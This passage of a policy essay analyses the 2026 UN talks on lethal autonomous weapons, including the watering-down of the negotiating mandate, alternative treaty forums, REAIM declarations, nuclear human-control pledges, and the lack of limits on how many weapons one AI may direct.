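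*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters' proposal was then weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account of the wording is detailed and fits the final result. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed alternatives to two key terms: "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".

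On Friday the majority began to make concessions. It accepted a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. It next gave up that presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

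The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. JURIST reports that it will then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore object during the drafting and again over the recommendation.

Officials and campaigners judged the outcome of the UN talks differently. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, hailed it as an achievement but allowed that the glass might be half empty (Keaten, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

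Thöni's view has some merit, since the previous mandate did not require the group to finish an instrument and the new one sets a date. But the word "negotiate" would have committed states to trying to reach an agreement. Without it, Russia can treat the next two years as more discussion. Russia had said in September that the group should "remain a forum for discussions".

### Could the majority go elsewhere?

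A single state can block a treaty in the CCW, but supporters can negotiate one elsewhere. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, states adopted a separate treaty in 1997, and they did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks states that are serious about AI weapons will also have to go outside the CCW.

A separate treaty could have stricter rules, and governments could finish it without Russian or American consent. It might also influence states that never join, as the mine treaty did for some years by making mines harder to buy and to defend in public. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and since 2025 several European countries that border Russia have left it because they feared an invasion. Autonomous weapons are more useful than mines to a modern army, so states would be more tempted to stay out or leave.

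South Africa wants a clear negotiating mandate, but in September it warned against moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), saying separate forums would deepen divisions. South Korea, India and Russia also want to keep the talks in the CCW. Panama mentioned a halfway option under Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of parties to call a conference on a new protocol. This would stop a single state from blocking the start of negotiations, though probably not from blocking adoption of the result.

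The UN General Assembly is another possible forum because it votes by majority. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they show how positions have moved. It adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, the second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, and the third in December 2025 by 164 to 6. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, while Russia opposed all of them. In the third, the Assembly called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for that wording and still prefer to talk for several more years, so the 164 states in favour do not necessarily all want a treaty now.

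### REAIM and the nuclear pledges

The CCW talks leave out much of military AI, including decision-support systems. Since 2023, states have discussed non-binding principles for this wider field at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague, both the United States and China endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Non-binding declarations should be easy to sign, so the falling numbers are a bad sign for efforts to reach a treaty by starting with voluntary principles.

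Governments have made their strongest commitments to human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

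The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American promise also covers the actions that inform it. A president who ordered a launch because an AI had misread radar data would have kept the agreement, since a human made the decision. Whether the president had also kept the American promise would depend on whether a person had checked the warning, as Petrov did in 1983. Russia has made no comparable pledge. The United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that the General Assembly adopted in late 2025.

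### Does any text limit how many weapons one AI may direct?

None of these documents does, though the December draft came closest. It told states to limit the "scale of the operation", including the types of target, duration, area and "number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". A limit on engagements could restrain an AI that directs a large force, but its effect depends on what counts as one weapon system.

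Suppose a military limits each LAWS to 5 engagements, and one AI directs 1,000 drones. The AI may carry out 5,000 engagements if each drone counts as a separate system, but only 5 if the AI and its drones count as one system. Both readings are possible because the December draft and the September characterization both let one system contain several weapons. A military that wanted to put many weapons under one AI would naturally count each weapon as a separate system.

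Even this indirect limit seems to have been dropped from the adopted report. In den Bosch's description of the report covers the characterization, existing law, prohibitions, human judgement, risk reduction and accountability, but does not mention how much of a force one AI may command. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and France also left the matter out of their lists of what the text still needed. The omission is understandable, since delegates have spent years on whether a person controls a weapon, and the CCW has traditionally regulated types of weapon rather than the organisation of armies.

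Several of the draft's elements would slightly reduce the risk of placing offensive weapons under a single AI system. A ban on effects that users cannot anticipate might rule out a very large swarm whose members react to each other in unforeseen ways. The requirement of a "responsible chain of command and control" would keep an officer answerable for the AI's orders, but it would not limit how many weapons one officer could answer for. The talks also do not cover an AI that proposes every target to a person.

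The group could close part of the gap in 2027 and 2028 by applying the limit on engagements to all weapons that take orders from the same AI. Other states would find it hard to check compliance, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell which program will direct them, and the owner could change the program after the inspectors left. Such a limit might therefore have to begin as a national rule that a government adopts for its own protection.
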